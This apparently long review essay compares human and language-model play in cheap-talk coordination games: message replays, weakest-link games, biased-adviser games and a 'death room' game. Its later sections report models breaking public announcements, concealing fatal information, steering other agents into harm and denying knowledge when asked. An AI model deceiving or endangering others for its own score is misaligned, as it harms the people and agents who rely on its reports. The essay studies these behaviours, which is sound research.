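Adding messages to an experiment changes several things at once. The agent reads extra instructions, writes a sentence, sees text from its partner and makes its choice at the end of a longer prompt. Any of these could affect a language model's choice, even if the message contained nothing useful. Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment can't separate these effects.

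Lorè and colleagues tried to separate them in their own games. They took 20 pairs from each combination in the condition with messages and revisited all 38,400 of their decisions. At each decision, they changed only the text just before the request for an action and recorded the probabilities the model gave to A and B. They left earlier rounds, including earlier messages, unchanged.

From these probabilities they calculated how often an agent would be expected to switch. If the probability of A is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, independent draws give different actions with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. This can be rewritten as

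(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is probability drift, which is large when the model's preference changes between rounds. The other two measure action uncertainty, which is large when the model's probabilities within a round are close to even. A model that gives A a probability of 0.5 in both rounds has an expected switching rate of 50%, all of it from uncertainty. For a model whose probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the rate is 82%, of which 64 percentage points come from drift. To switch less, the first model would need a stronger preference within each round, while the second would need to keep the same preference between rounds.

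The next table shows how much each kind of text reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with deleting the latest message. Negative numbers mean that expected switching increased. The unrelated text was a few plain facts, such as that grass is green.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
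| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, unrelated text had 57% of the immediate effect of a real message (7.4 of 12.9 points). By this comparison, that share of the effect could come from the mere presence of text, and the rest depends on getting a relevant message from the partner. Unrelated text mostly reduced Qwen's uncertainty within a round, by 6.4 points, and barely changed how much its preference drifted from one round to the next. The real message reduced uncertainty by 8.7 points and drift by 4.2.

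Unrelated text steadied Falcon slightly more than a real message did, so the message's content isn't needed to explain Falcon's immediate gain. The latest message made Gemma and Granite less uncertain within a round, but their preferences then shifted more between rounds, leaving no net gain.

Content did matter to all four models in another sense. When the unrelated facts appeared as the partner's message, every model was less steady than with no message. Real messages did better than the unrelated facts by 21 points for Qwen, 10 for Granite, 6 for Gemma and 5 for Falcon. But these gaps overstate how useful real messages are, because part of each gap comes from the harm done by the unrelated facts.

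Qwen became just as steady when it read its own message under its partner's name as when it read the partner's actual message. If messages worked by conveying a particular partner's intentions, this swap might have weakened their effect. But two copies of one model probably write similar messages, so the swap may not have changed the content much.

These effects are small compared with the falls in switching over whole games, which averaged 83 points for Qwen and 74 for Granite across the four games. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the replayed decisions came from games in which agents had exchanged messages from the start. Their play was already steady, and earlier messages were still in view. The latest message had no immediate benefit for Granite, so the large overall effect must come from something that builds up during play, perhaps earlier messages, the agent's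 own writing or the steadier history that they produce.

A second replay tested whether agents interpret a message in light of the partner's last action. Lorè and colleagues showed each model a partner who had last played A or B and now said it would pursue either mutual benefit or its own highest score. After the partner had played A, the selfish message made every model less steady than the cooperative one did, by 3 points for Qwen, 12 for Gemma, 20 for Granite and 40 for Falcon. After the partner had played B, the selfish message made Gemma steadier by 24 points and Granite by 13, with smaller changes for the other two. One interpretation is that the models are steadier when a partner's message fits its last action. That would mean they respond to content, and the combined effect of message and history appeared in the stag hunt for all four models. But the test measured only steadiness,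 so it doesn't show whether the cooperative message made an agent more likely to hunt stag, as cheap talk theory predicts.

Madmoun and Lahlou have separate evidence that the content of a text can change how agents play, although the text came from outside the game. Some of their agents played a series of simpler games before the public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote them a short strategic lesson, which often recommended early defection. Agents with these lessons earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for agents who had played no earlier games. Agents who played the earlier games but received only bland advice to think carefully earned 251.1. Agents expected inevitable betrayal in 62% of their written reasoning with the strategic lessons and in under 5% with the bland advice.

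Finally, Lorè and colleagues looked for the effect of messages inside Qwen and Falcon, using only the prisoner's dilemma. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations that followed cooperative messages and those that followed selfish ones, balancing the partner's last action across the two groups, and took the difference between the averages. They then removed this component from one layer at a time whenever an agent chose an action, and continued the game with the altered choices.

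Removing it from the first 18 of the 28 layers did not significantly increase switching, but removing it from layers 20 to 24 did in both models. The effect in Qwen was largest at layer 22, where switching rose from 6% to 70%. The altered Qwen still assigned high probability to each choice, so the intervention had restored something like its alternation without messages rather than making it play at random.

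This shows that steady play depends on the component, but not that messages produce steady play through it. The cooperative and selfish messages favour different actions, so the component may partly represent a preference for A or B. Lorè and colleagues also didn't check whether removing a random component of the same kind would disrupt play as much.

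## Group size and the weakest-link game

Most of the games so far had two players. Coordination gets harder as groups grow, because a single cautious member can spoil the result for everyone. Economists study this problem with the weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. A team that can't publish its report until the slowest member finishes is in roughly this position.

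In the version that researchers gave to language models, five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and an agent's payoff is

3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses the same effort *k*, each agent gets 3*k* − 2*k* = *k*. An agent that alone raises its effort by one unit loses 2, because the lowest effort is still *k*. An agent that alone lowers its effort by one unit saves 2 but loses 3, because the lowest effort falls too. Every common effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the six equilibria are Pareto-ranked, with payoffs from 0 to 5 per agent.

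Suppose four agents choose 5 and the fifth chooses 4. The fifth gets 4 and the others get 2 each, whereas all five would have received 5 if the fifth had also chosen 5. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent here loses by slacking while others work, so it holds back only if it fears that someone else will.

### How doubt adds up

An extra unit of effort always subtracts 2 from an agent's payoff, and it adds 3 if every other agent chooses at least as much effort. The extra unit is worth choosing if the agent believes the chance of this is at least 2/3, and the threshold is the same for every unit. In a group of *n*, if each of the others matches the extra unit independently with probability *r*, the condition is *r*ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 2/3. For five agents, *r* must be at least about 0.90.

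The table shows how confident an agent needs to be in each of the others. The last column is for games in which a unit costs half of what it can return, as in two of the experiments below.

| Players | Threshold 2/3 | Threshold 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With the threshold at 2/3, an agent that is 95% sure that each of the others will match a higher effort should raise its own in a group of five, where the chance that all four match is 81%. In a group of nine, the chance that all eight match is 66%, just below the threshold, so the agent should not raise its effort.

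Coordination is even harder when an agent has no idea what the others will do. If it thinks they pick efforts from 0 to 5 at random, a single partner has an 83% chance of choosing at least 1, so some effort is worthwhile. With four others, the chance that all of them choose at least 1 is only 48%, and the best choice is 0. In the level-*k* model, every player from level 1 up would therefore choose 0 in a group of five without communication.

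These figures assume that the others decide independently. If a public message leads them all to make the same choice, group size no longer matters, as in the four-player stag hunt, and being two-thirds sure of that choice is enough.

Aumann's objection to such messages is weak here. An agent that plans an effort of 2 wants the others to choose at least 2 and doesn't care whether they go higher, so it neither gains nor loses by announcing 5. A hare hunter in Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player stag hunt is in much the same position.

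### Nine people, with and without messages

People usually do badly in this game when they can't talk. The classic evidence is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), where groups typically failed to reach the efficient equilibrium and larger groups faced more uncertainty. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) attributed the pattern to players' uncertainty about each other, which the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium don't capture.

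Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, repeated the game with messages added. They had 252 people play eight rounds in groups of nine. In each round, everyone chose a number from 1 to 7. In the minimum game, raising one's number by 1 cost 10 cents and returned 20 cents if it also raised the group's lowest number. Each person earned $1.30 in a round if all nine chose 7, and $0.70 if all chose 1. In some groups, everyone first sent the number they planned to choose, then saw how many people had sent each number. After the round they learned the lowest choice but not who had made it.

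Without messages, about 80% of participants started at 7, but if nine people each choose 7 with a probability of 80%, the chance that all nine do is only 13%. In three of the four silent groups, someone chose 1 in the first round, and the others soon cut their own numbers. Because they tried for the best equilibrium and failed, members of the silent groups earned an average of $4.44 over the eight rounds. They would have earned $5.60 in the worst equilibrium, by choosing 1 every time.

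Blume and Ortmann also ran a median game, in which the group's middle choice replaced the lowest. One cautious person can't lower the median if the other eight choose 7.

| Game | Messages | Groups | Average earnings, out of $10.40 | Groups in which most members ended on 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | No | 4 | $4.44 | 0 |
| Minimum | Yes | 8 | $7.60 | 6 |
| Median | No | 8 | $8.76 | 2 |
| Median | Yes | 8 | $9.75 | 7 |

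Messages helped more in the minimum game, where silent groups did badly. The last column slightly overstates their benefit, because a majority choosing 7 is no use in that game if anyone chooses 1. Average earnings in the eight groups with messages ranged from $3.90 to the maximum of $10.40. With only four silent groups to compare, the difference in how many groups ended mostly on 7 is also just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.061), though the collapse of silent groups is well established.

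In the minimum game, messages seem to have helped mainly by letting groups try again after a disappointing round. Blume and Ortmann suggest that people used them to negotiate from one round to the next. The gain did not come from the first round, when about 80% of people again chose 7. Of those who announced 7 in that round, 86% chose it. Even at that high rate of honesty, the chance that eight people all keep their word is about 30%, and the last unit of effort pays only if the chance is at least 50%.

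Two of the eight groups stopped playing efficiently. One fell to the worst equilibrium, and the other settled around 4 and 5. Many people in these groups announced 7 and then chose a lower number. Others announced 1 and chose it, which was honest but didn't help the group.

In the median game, messages raised the share of people who started at 7 from 29% to 54%. Self-signalling may have contributed, since someone who plans to choose 4 earns the most if the median is 5, and less if it is 7, and so has a reason not to announce 7. But the median game is also less risky than the weakest-link game, and Blume and Ortmann ran the two games at different colleges, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of self-signalling.

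Players can also coordinate on the efficient equilibrium when they first bid for the right to take part, as they did in earlier experiments that Blume and Ortmann describe. Someone who has paid a dollar for a place presumably doesn't plan to earn 70 cents from it, and the other players know this. Cheap talk doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because messages are free.

### Fixed messages, free chat and leaders

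People who can send only a number from 1 to 7 can share what they plan to do but not why, and a list of nine numbers that don't all match is hard to interpret. In conversation, they could point out that everyone gains if they all choose 7, or ask the person who said 3 to reconsider.

How much the form of messages matters depends on the game. Charness, Feri and colleagues studied games on networks, where each person's payoff depends on their neighbours. Fixed messages worked well in a stag hunt. They had little effect in a harder game, where the efficient outcome was not an equilibrium, but free-form chat was very effective there. This fits the idea that a bare announcement is enough when it is self-committing, and that people need to say more when it isn't. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* also reports that free text improved efficiency, in games where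 the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. Brandts and Cooper (2025) similarly vary the form of messages, in a setting where a manager's agents hold private information.

The weakest-link game is closer to the stag hunt, since any effort level that all players choose together is an equilibrium. Fixed messages should therefore be able to work, and they largely did in six of Blume and Ortmann's eight groups. We don't know whether chat would have helped the other two.

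A group can have a leader instead of letting everyone speak. In *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) studied two kinds of leader in a weakest-link game where the gains from coordinating were small compared with the losses from a mismatch. One kind suggested an effort level but was free to choose another, while the other chose first and the rest of the group saw the choice. Without a leader, groups in this game went to the worst equilibrium.

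A leader avoids the problem of conflicting messages because there is only one number to follow. But followers still depend on each other. In a group of five with a threshold of 2/3, a follower who sees the leader choose 5 must still be 87% sure of each of the other three members, instead of 90% sure of each of four. Even a leader whose effort is visible therefore removes little of the risk directly, so leadership has to work by changing what the followers expect from each other.

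### Five copies of one model

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games, including the weakest-link game with efforts from 0 to 5. Each round had three stages. First, each agent wrote a private plan covering what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. Next, in a fixed order, each agent read the earlier announcements and made its own public announcement, which contained an intended action and a free-text message. Finally, each agent read all the announcements and a reminder of its own plan, then privately chose its effort.

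After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. They then rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and these ratings appeared in their instructions for the next plan. Each model played 20 ten-round games against copies of itself, for a total of 1,000 decisions per model. A decision counts as fully honest if the plan, the announcement and the action all agree.

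| Model | Average payoff | Highest payoff of any agent | Fully honest decisions | Broken announcements, first round | Broken announcements, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.44 | 4 | 73% | 72% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 3 | 80% | 57% | 11% |

Every Claude agent chose 5 in every round of every game, as it had said it would. GPT-5.2 and Llama did much worse. Honesty doesn't explain the gap between those two, because GPT-5.2 was honest slightly more often than Llama but earned about a quarter as much.

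A group's highest payoff equals its lowest effort, *m*, because the agent who chose *m* earns 3*m* − 2*m* = *m* and nobody in the group can earn more. No GPT-5.2 agent earned more than 3 in any of the 200 rounds, so the five agents in a group never all chose 4 or more in the same round. The five agents in a Llama group never all chose 5.

The clearest case is GPT-5.2's fourth round, in which agents broke only 1% of their announcements yet earned an average of 0.64. False announcements can't explain such a low payoff, so the agents must have announced low or unequal efforts and then done what they said. Shi and colleagues don't report the efforts, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from low effort and how much from unequal effort. Honest talk can therefore leave a group close to the worst equilibrium, much as people in the third game of Clark and colleagues used truthful announcements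 to agree on hare.

If one agent announces an effort of 1 and the others believe it, none of them can gain by choosing more than 1. Truthful announcements help the others avoid wasted effort, but they also lower everyone's effort to the lowest number announced. If each of five agents independently has a 90% chance of announcing 5, at least one will announce a lower number in about 40% of groups.

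The early rounds may have made matters worse. More than half of GPT-5.2's announcements were false in the first round, so its agents had good reason to ignore them and play safe. The share fell to about 7% in the eighth and ninth rounds. At that rate, the chance that all four other agents keep their word is 75%, which is above the threshold, so announcements had become reliable enough to act on. Payoffs still hardly moved, perhaps because the agents were by then accurately announcing low effort. Announcements of 5 may also have been less reliable than average, and the agents may have known it.

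GPT-5.2 agents earned far less than Llama agents, but they rated each other about as trustworthy, with an average of 3.7 out of 5. The ratings don't reflect the difference in earnings because an agent that predictably does little still counts as trustworthy.

Shi and colleagues ran no groups without announcements, so we can't tell from their experiment whether talk helped any of the three models. Claude agents chose 5 from the first round, before they had any record of each other's reliability, and might well have done the same without talk. GPT-5.2 might have done better or worse without it. The prompts could also have encouraged the early false announcements, since they contain separate questions about what an agent plans to do and what it will say.

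### One different agent in the group

Shi and colleagues also replaced one of the five agents with a different model, which spoke either first or last. The table shows what the other four earned on average.

| Different agent | Other four agents | Payoff of the four when it spoke first | When it spoke last | When all five were the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 3.84 | 4.82 | 5.00 |
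| Llama | Claude | 3.71 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 1.53 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude | Llama | 2.33 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 1.67 | 1.28 | 2.44 |

A single agent can lower the group's minimum but can't raise it alone, and the results mostly reflect this. When one GPT-5.2 agent spoke first in a group with four Claude agents, the Claude agents each scored more than a point lower. When one Claude agent spoke first among GPT-5.2 agents, the GPT-5.2 agents' scores rose by about 0.9 but stayed far below 5.

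The order of speaking seems to matter when Claude and GPT-5.2 play together. A GPT-5.2 agent hurt the group much less when it spoke after four Claude agents than when it spoke before them. When it spoke last, the group came close to the maximum. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents, the agents never all chose an effort of 4 or more. Since every agent reads every announcement before choosing its effort, the difference between speaking first and last must come from what the agents announced. This is the experiment's best evidence that announcements affected play. The order effect was less consistent in groups with Llama, and each figure is based on only 20 games.

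Claude's honesty also depended on which agents it played with. It always kept to its announcements when playing with copies of itself, but among four GPT-5.2 agents its deception rate was 60% when it spoke first and 13% when it spoke last. When Claude spoke first, its final effort was consistent with the GPT-5.2 agents' announcements 91% of the time, while theirs were consistent with Claude's only 39% of the time. Claude probably announced a high effort, then lowered it after the others announced lower ones. This can't fully explain the deviations, though, because 57% of them were already in Claude's private plan.

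The different agent's average payoff was always within 0.4 of what the others earned, so neither side gained much at the other's expense. Everyone receives the same reward for the group's lowest effort, so an agent can earn more than the others only by working less than they do, which also lowers its own reward.

### Ten players in two groups

The broadest evidence on this game comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which covers 41 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, ten copies of a model formed two groups of five and played five rounds. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the lowest effort among all ten agents, minus its own. An extra unit of effort is worthwhile if the chance that the other nine agents all match it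 is at least 1/2, which requires a chance of about 0.93 for each of them if they choose independently.

The models appear to do much better than people. Kumar and colleagues found that 64% of results were within 20% of the efficient outcome, whereas people in such games usually drift down to an average effort of about 3 or 4. If many models choose high efforts without messages, Claude's perfect score in the experiment by Shi and colleagues is weak evidence about the effect of talk.

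Kumar and colleagues measure average effort, but payoffs in this game depend on the lowest effort. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, which counts as close to efficient even though the nine lose 10 points each and the tenth gets nothing. Some of the high efforts may also come from a tendency to pick large numbers rather than from coordination. Several small models chose almost the maximum here, but they also took almost the maximum from a shared pool in another game, where taking less was the cooperative choice. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 chose more moderate efforts.

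Group size had no credible effect on how close the models came to the efficient outcome. This need not contradict the arithmetic above, because the estimate combines all six games in the study and also relies on average behaviour. If each agent has a fixed chance of choosing a low effort, the chance that nobody chooses one falls as the group grows, even though the average effort stays the same.

The software also has an optional discussion stage, in which agents send messages of one to three sentences to their own group before they choose. This would leave each agent uncertain about the five in the other group. Even if discussion made an agent completely sure of its four partners, it would still need to be 87% sure of each of the other five. Kumar and colleagues do not report a comparison of play with and without discussion. Their set-up would be well suited to comparing the lowest effort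 when the same ten agents play in silence, talk within their groups, or talk all together.

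## Messages about facts only one agent knows

Artemis's message "I will hunt stag" is about her own future choice. A speaker can also report a fact that the listener doesn't know, such as where the deer are or, as in Baliga and Morris's example, how much an investment would cost. A group needs these reports when the best outcome depends on such facts. The listener then has to consider whether the speaker would gain by misreporting them.

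### How much a biased adviser can reveal

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender learns a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either one's payoff. The sender is roughly like a mechanic who knows how much work a car needs and wants the owner to pay for slightly more.

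*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case in which the fact is a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to ω, while the sender wants ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Each agent loses the square of the distance between the action taken and its own ideal action.

Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the receiver believes any number the sender gives. If ω is 0.50, the sender says 0.55. A receiver who expects this subtracts 0.05, so the sender does better to say 0.60, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be an equilibrium.

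Vague reports can be credible even when the sender's ideal action, ω + *b*, differs from the receiver's. Suppose the sender reports only which of several intervals contains ω, and the receiver chooses the middle of that interval. A sender whose ω falls exactly on a cut *t* between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or senders just to one side of the cut would switch to the other message. The sender's ideal action there, *t* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the receiver's two actions. If the interval below the cut has length *L* and the one above has length *M*, those actions are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2, and their midpoint is *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4. This equals *t* + *b* only if *M* = *L* + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

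With *N* intervals, the first of length *L*₁, the lengths add up to *NL*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. *L*₁ is therefore positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. For *b* = 0.05, this term is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so there can be at most three. With three, the lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, the cuts are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the receiver's actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Reports of high numbers have to be vaguer because the sender is always tempted to exaggerate.

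Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct one.

Equilibria with fewer intervals are also possible, including the babbling equilibrium, which has only one. The table gives average losses for *b* = 0.05, so lower numbers are better.

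| Messages | Cuts | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval (babbling) | None | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.40 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Exact truth (not an equilibrium) | – | 0 | 0.0025 |

Before the sender learns ω, both players prefer the three-interval equilibrium to the two-interval one, and either of these to the one-interval equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel prove this ranking under some further assumptions. The equilibria are therefore Pareto-ranked, like those of the stag hunt, and the players can get stuck in a worse one.

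Once the sender knows the fact, the players may no longer agree on which equilibrium is better. If ω is 0.45, the sender's ideal action is 0.50. Babbling leads to that action, while the three-interval equilibrium leads to 0.30, so the sender prefers babbling. The players would therefore do best to agree on how they will communicate before the sender learns ω.

If several listeners hear the same vague public report, they can still match by all choosing the same action, such as 0.30. They lose accuracy, because that action may be some way from the best one.

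### Admitting who has less to lose

Cabrales and colleagues studied private facts in a battle of the sexes game with 144 students at the University of York. Matching on a player's own favourite paid that player 1, and a mismatch paid nothing. Matching on the partner's favourite paid either 0.65 or 0.90. Each player knew only their own number, which had a 40% chance of being 0.90. If the numbers differed, the pair earned the most when the player with 0.90 accepted the other's favourite. Before choosing, one player, both or neither announced their number, depending on the condition. Everyone played 20 rounds with changing partners.

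Suppose only Susan can speak, and Roberto insists on his favourite if she says 0.90 and concedes if she says 0.65. If her number is really 0.90, she gets 0.90 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. Honest talk is therefore not an equilibrium unless something else, such as a bad conscience, lowers her payoff from lying by more than 0.10. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* develops this idea.

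If both players can speak, honesty is an equilibrium, but only by a small margin. When their announcements differ, the player who said 0.90 concedes, and when they match, both randomise. If Susan's number is 0.90 and she lies by saying 0.65, she now gets her favourite for certain only if Roberto says 0.90. If he says 0.65, they randomise and may miss each other. With these payoffs, a player whose number is 0.90 can expect 0.729 from telling the truth and 0.727 from lying.

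People told the truth about equally often in both conditions, 81% of the time with one speaker and 78% with two. Among single speakers, the incentive to lie made almost no difference. Those who could gain by lying were honest 79% of the time, and those who could only lose by it were honest 82% of the time, so some people lied against their own interest.

Pairs matched 69% of the time with one speaker, 63% with two and 52% without talk. Honesty didn't help two speakers with equal numbers. When both told the truth, they still had no way to decide who should concede, and they mismatched 48% of the time. With only one speaker, the number heard always settles who should concede, but listeners didn't always go along with it. After hearing 0.65, listeners conceded 81% of the time if their own number was 0.90 and 66% of the time if it was also 0.65. Payoffs were higher with one speaker than with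 two, but the evidence for that difference is modest (*p* = 0.08, six independent groups per condition).

### A manager who has to ask

In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, Brandts and Cooper (2025) used a game where matching actions is fairly easy but matching on the right action is hard. Two agents each take an action from 1 to 5, and mismatches reduce their payoffs. The first agent wants both to take action 5, and the second wants both to take action 1. Their total payoff is highest when both actions equal the state, a number from 1 to 5 that is redrawn each round. The agents know the state, but their manager, who earns the sum of their payoffs, doesn't.

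In state 1, the agents get 26 and 54 if both take action 1, and 32 each if both take action 3. The first agent therefore wants the manager to think the state is higher than it is. If the manager chooses both actions after hearing the agents' reports, the only equilibria without randomising are babbling ones, in which the manager ignores the reports and always chooses action 3 for both agents. Because the agents have opposite biases, they can't even send the interval reports in Crawford and Sobel's model, which reveal only the range the state falls in.

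In each condition, 27 groups played 18 rounds. The table covers the last nine. The final column shows total payoffs, scaled so that always choosing 3 scores 0% and always matching the state scores 100%.

| Who chose the actions | Messages | Actions matched | Gain over always choosing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | None | 69.5% | −108.3% |
| Agents | Fixed messages between agents | 77.8% | −57.5% |
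| Agents | Fixed advice from the manager | 69.5% | −77.4% |
| Agents | Chat between agents | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Agents | Chat including the manager | 90.9% | 2.8% |
| Manager | Fixed reports from agents | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| Manager | Chat with agents | 100% | 44.3% |

Only groups with both chat and a manager in control did significantly better than always choosing 3. They succeeded because their agents hardly ever lied. When agents had to pick a number to report, 41.6% of their reports were false. In chat, agents lied about the state 1.0% of the time, told the truth 48.3% of the time, and otherwise didn't mention it. One honest report was enough, and in 77% of rounds managers received one that the other agent didn't contradict, compared with 31% when agents had to pick a number.

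The stakes affected honesty only when reports were fixed. With fixed reports, agents told the truth 88% of the time in the state that suited them best and 25% of the time in the state that suited them least. In chat, they told the truth 47% of the time in both states.

Managers also misused the fixed reports. When both agents reported the same number, that number was correct 98% of the time, but managers did not act on it in 18% of those cases. They could have gained 24% by following reports that agreed and choosing 3 otherwise.

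Brandts and Cooper also tested whether particular features of chat explained its success. They gave players buttons for asking what the state was, requesting the truth and accusing the other player of lying. Lies fell only to 28.6%, and total payoffs didn't improve. When one player lied, the other usually pointed it out, but no liar changed their report to the truth. Brandts and Cooper conclude that writing freely is necessary for the sharp fall in lying, perhaps because it makes people feel closer to each other. If so, language models won't necessarily become more honest just by writing in free text.

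### Language models as biased advisers

Lorè and Heydari review experiments on people in which senders tend to reveal more than equilibrium predicts and receivers tend to trust messages too much. Cabrales and colleagues cite later evidence that senders' extra honesty fades with experience.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders in the game with bias *b*. Each time, they gave the model ω, *b* and the payoff rule and asked for one short message. They used five levels of bias and 200 values of ω, and collected 39,569 messages across several prompts. A program estimated how much each model's messages revealed about ω, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). No other agent read the messages. The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format.

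| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. But they typically overstated the true value, ω, by the bias, *b*, so with a true value of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the message would be 0.62. A listener who knows this can subtract the bias and recover the true value, but one who doesn't is misled.

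Stating ω + *b* is also the best reply to a listener who takes numbers literally, because that listener would then choose exactly the action the sender wants. A level-1 sender in the level-*k* model would do the same. The results therefore fit a sender that expects a gullible listener at least as well as they fit one that wants to be open.

The tone of the prompt had a negligible effect on how much the models revealed, whether it was neutral, instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honest communication. At a bias of *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports across all three versions were within 0.002 of ω + *b*, so the appeal to honesty didn't remove the exaggeration.

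A hint about the equilibrium made much more difference. When the prompt gave the correct number of intervals, the four models that reason before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the standard formula instead of deriving the intervals. When the prompt gave an impossibly high number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly named correct intervals anyway, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

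With the hint, the sender's loss rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The program had already learned to correct for the exaggeration, so being vague didn't help the sender. The benchmark therefore can't show whether models would hide information when doing so benefits them.

### Warnings that other agents doubt

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests eight recent models in a game where an agent can gain by hiding information. Four agents, each running on a different model, choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two who share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent privately learns which room is the death room, and the other three don't know that anyone has this information. The agents exchange free-text messages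 for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to vote for a room. Each vote is final and immediately public.

If the informed agent stays silent and the four agents spread out, it gets 2 points and the others average 1. If it warns them and all four avoid the death room, two agents have to share a room, so everyone averages 1.5 if each is equally likely to be one of them. A warning raises the group's total from 5 to 6 but lowers the informed agent's average by half a point.

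Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their broad definition includes keeping quiet while another agent heads for the death room. The deception took the form of outright false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge in only one game. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent as part of a plan to spread out, while Grok mostly stayed silent or endorsed someone else's plan. Free text didn't keep the informed agents honest, though their prompt told them to maximise their own score and said the others didn't know they were informed.

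Honest agents had trouble getting the others to listen. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 81% of the games where the informed agent named it outright, compared with 95% of the rest. Across all games with an honest informed agent, 44% of the listeners who voiced doubt about a warning entered the death room, compared with 21% of those who didn't. Doubt may not have caused the whole difference, since models that doubt more may also differ in other ways.

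The doubters had good reasons, since their prompt said that nobody could identify the death room by looking at it and didn't mention that anyone had been told which room it was. An agent could also gain by falsely calling a food room deadly and then taking it alone. In a second version, Casey and colleagues told everyone that one agent knew the death room, without saying which agent. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games where someone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%, or one game in 229. The listeners' earlier doubts seem to have come largely from not knowing that anyone could be informed, rather than from a general distrust of messages.

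When the other agents knew that someone was informed, most informed agents became more honest. The deception rate fell from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Staying silent was also harder, and agents more often had to choose between the truth and a lie. The number of games classified as deceptive because of an outright false statement rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information when asked. In another version, the prompt told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5 changed much; its deception rate fell from 100% to 76%.

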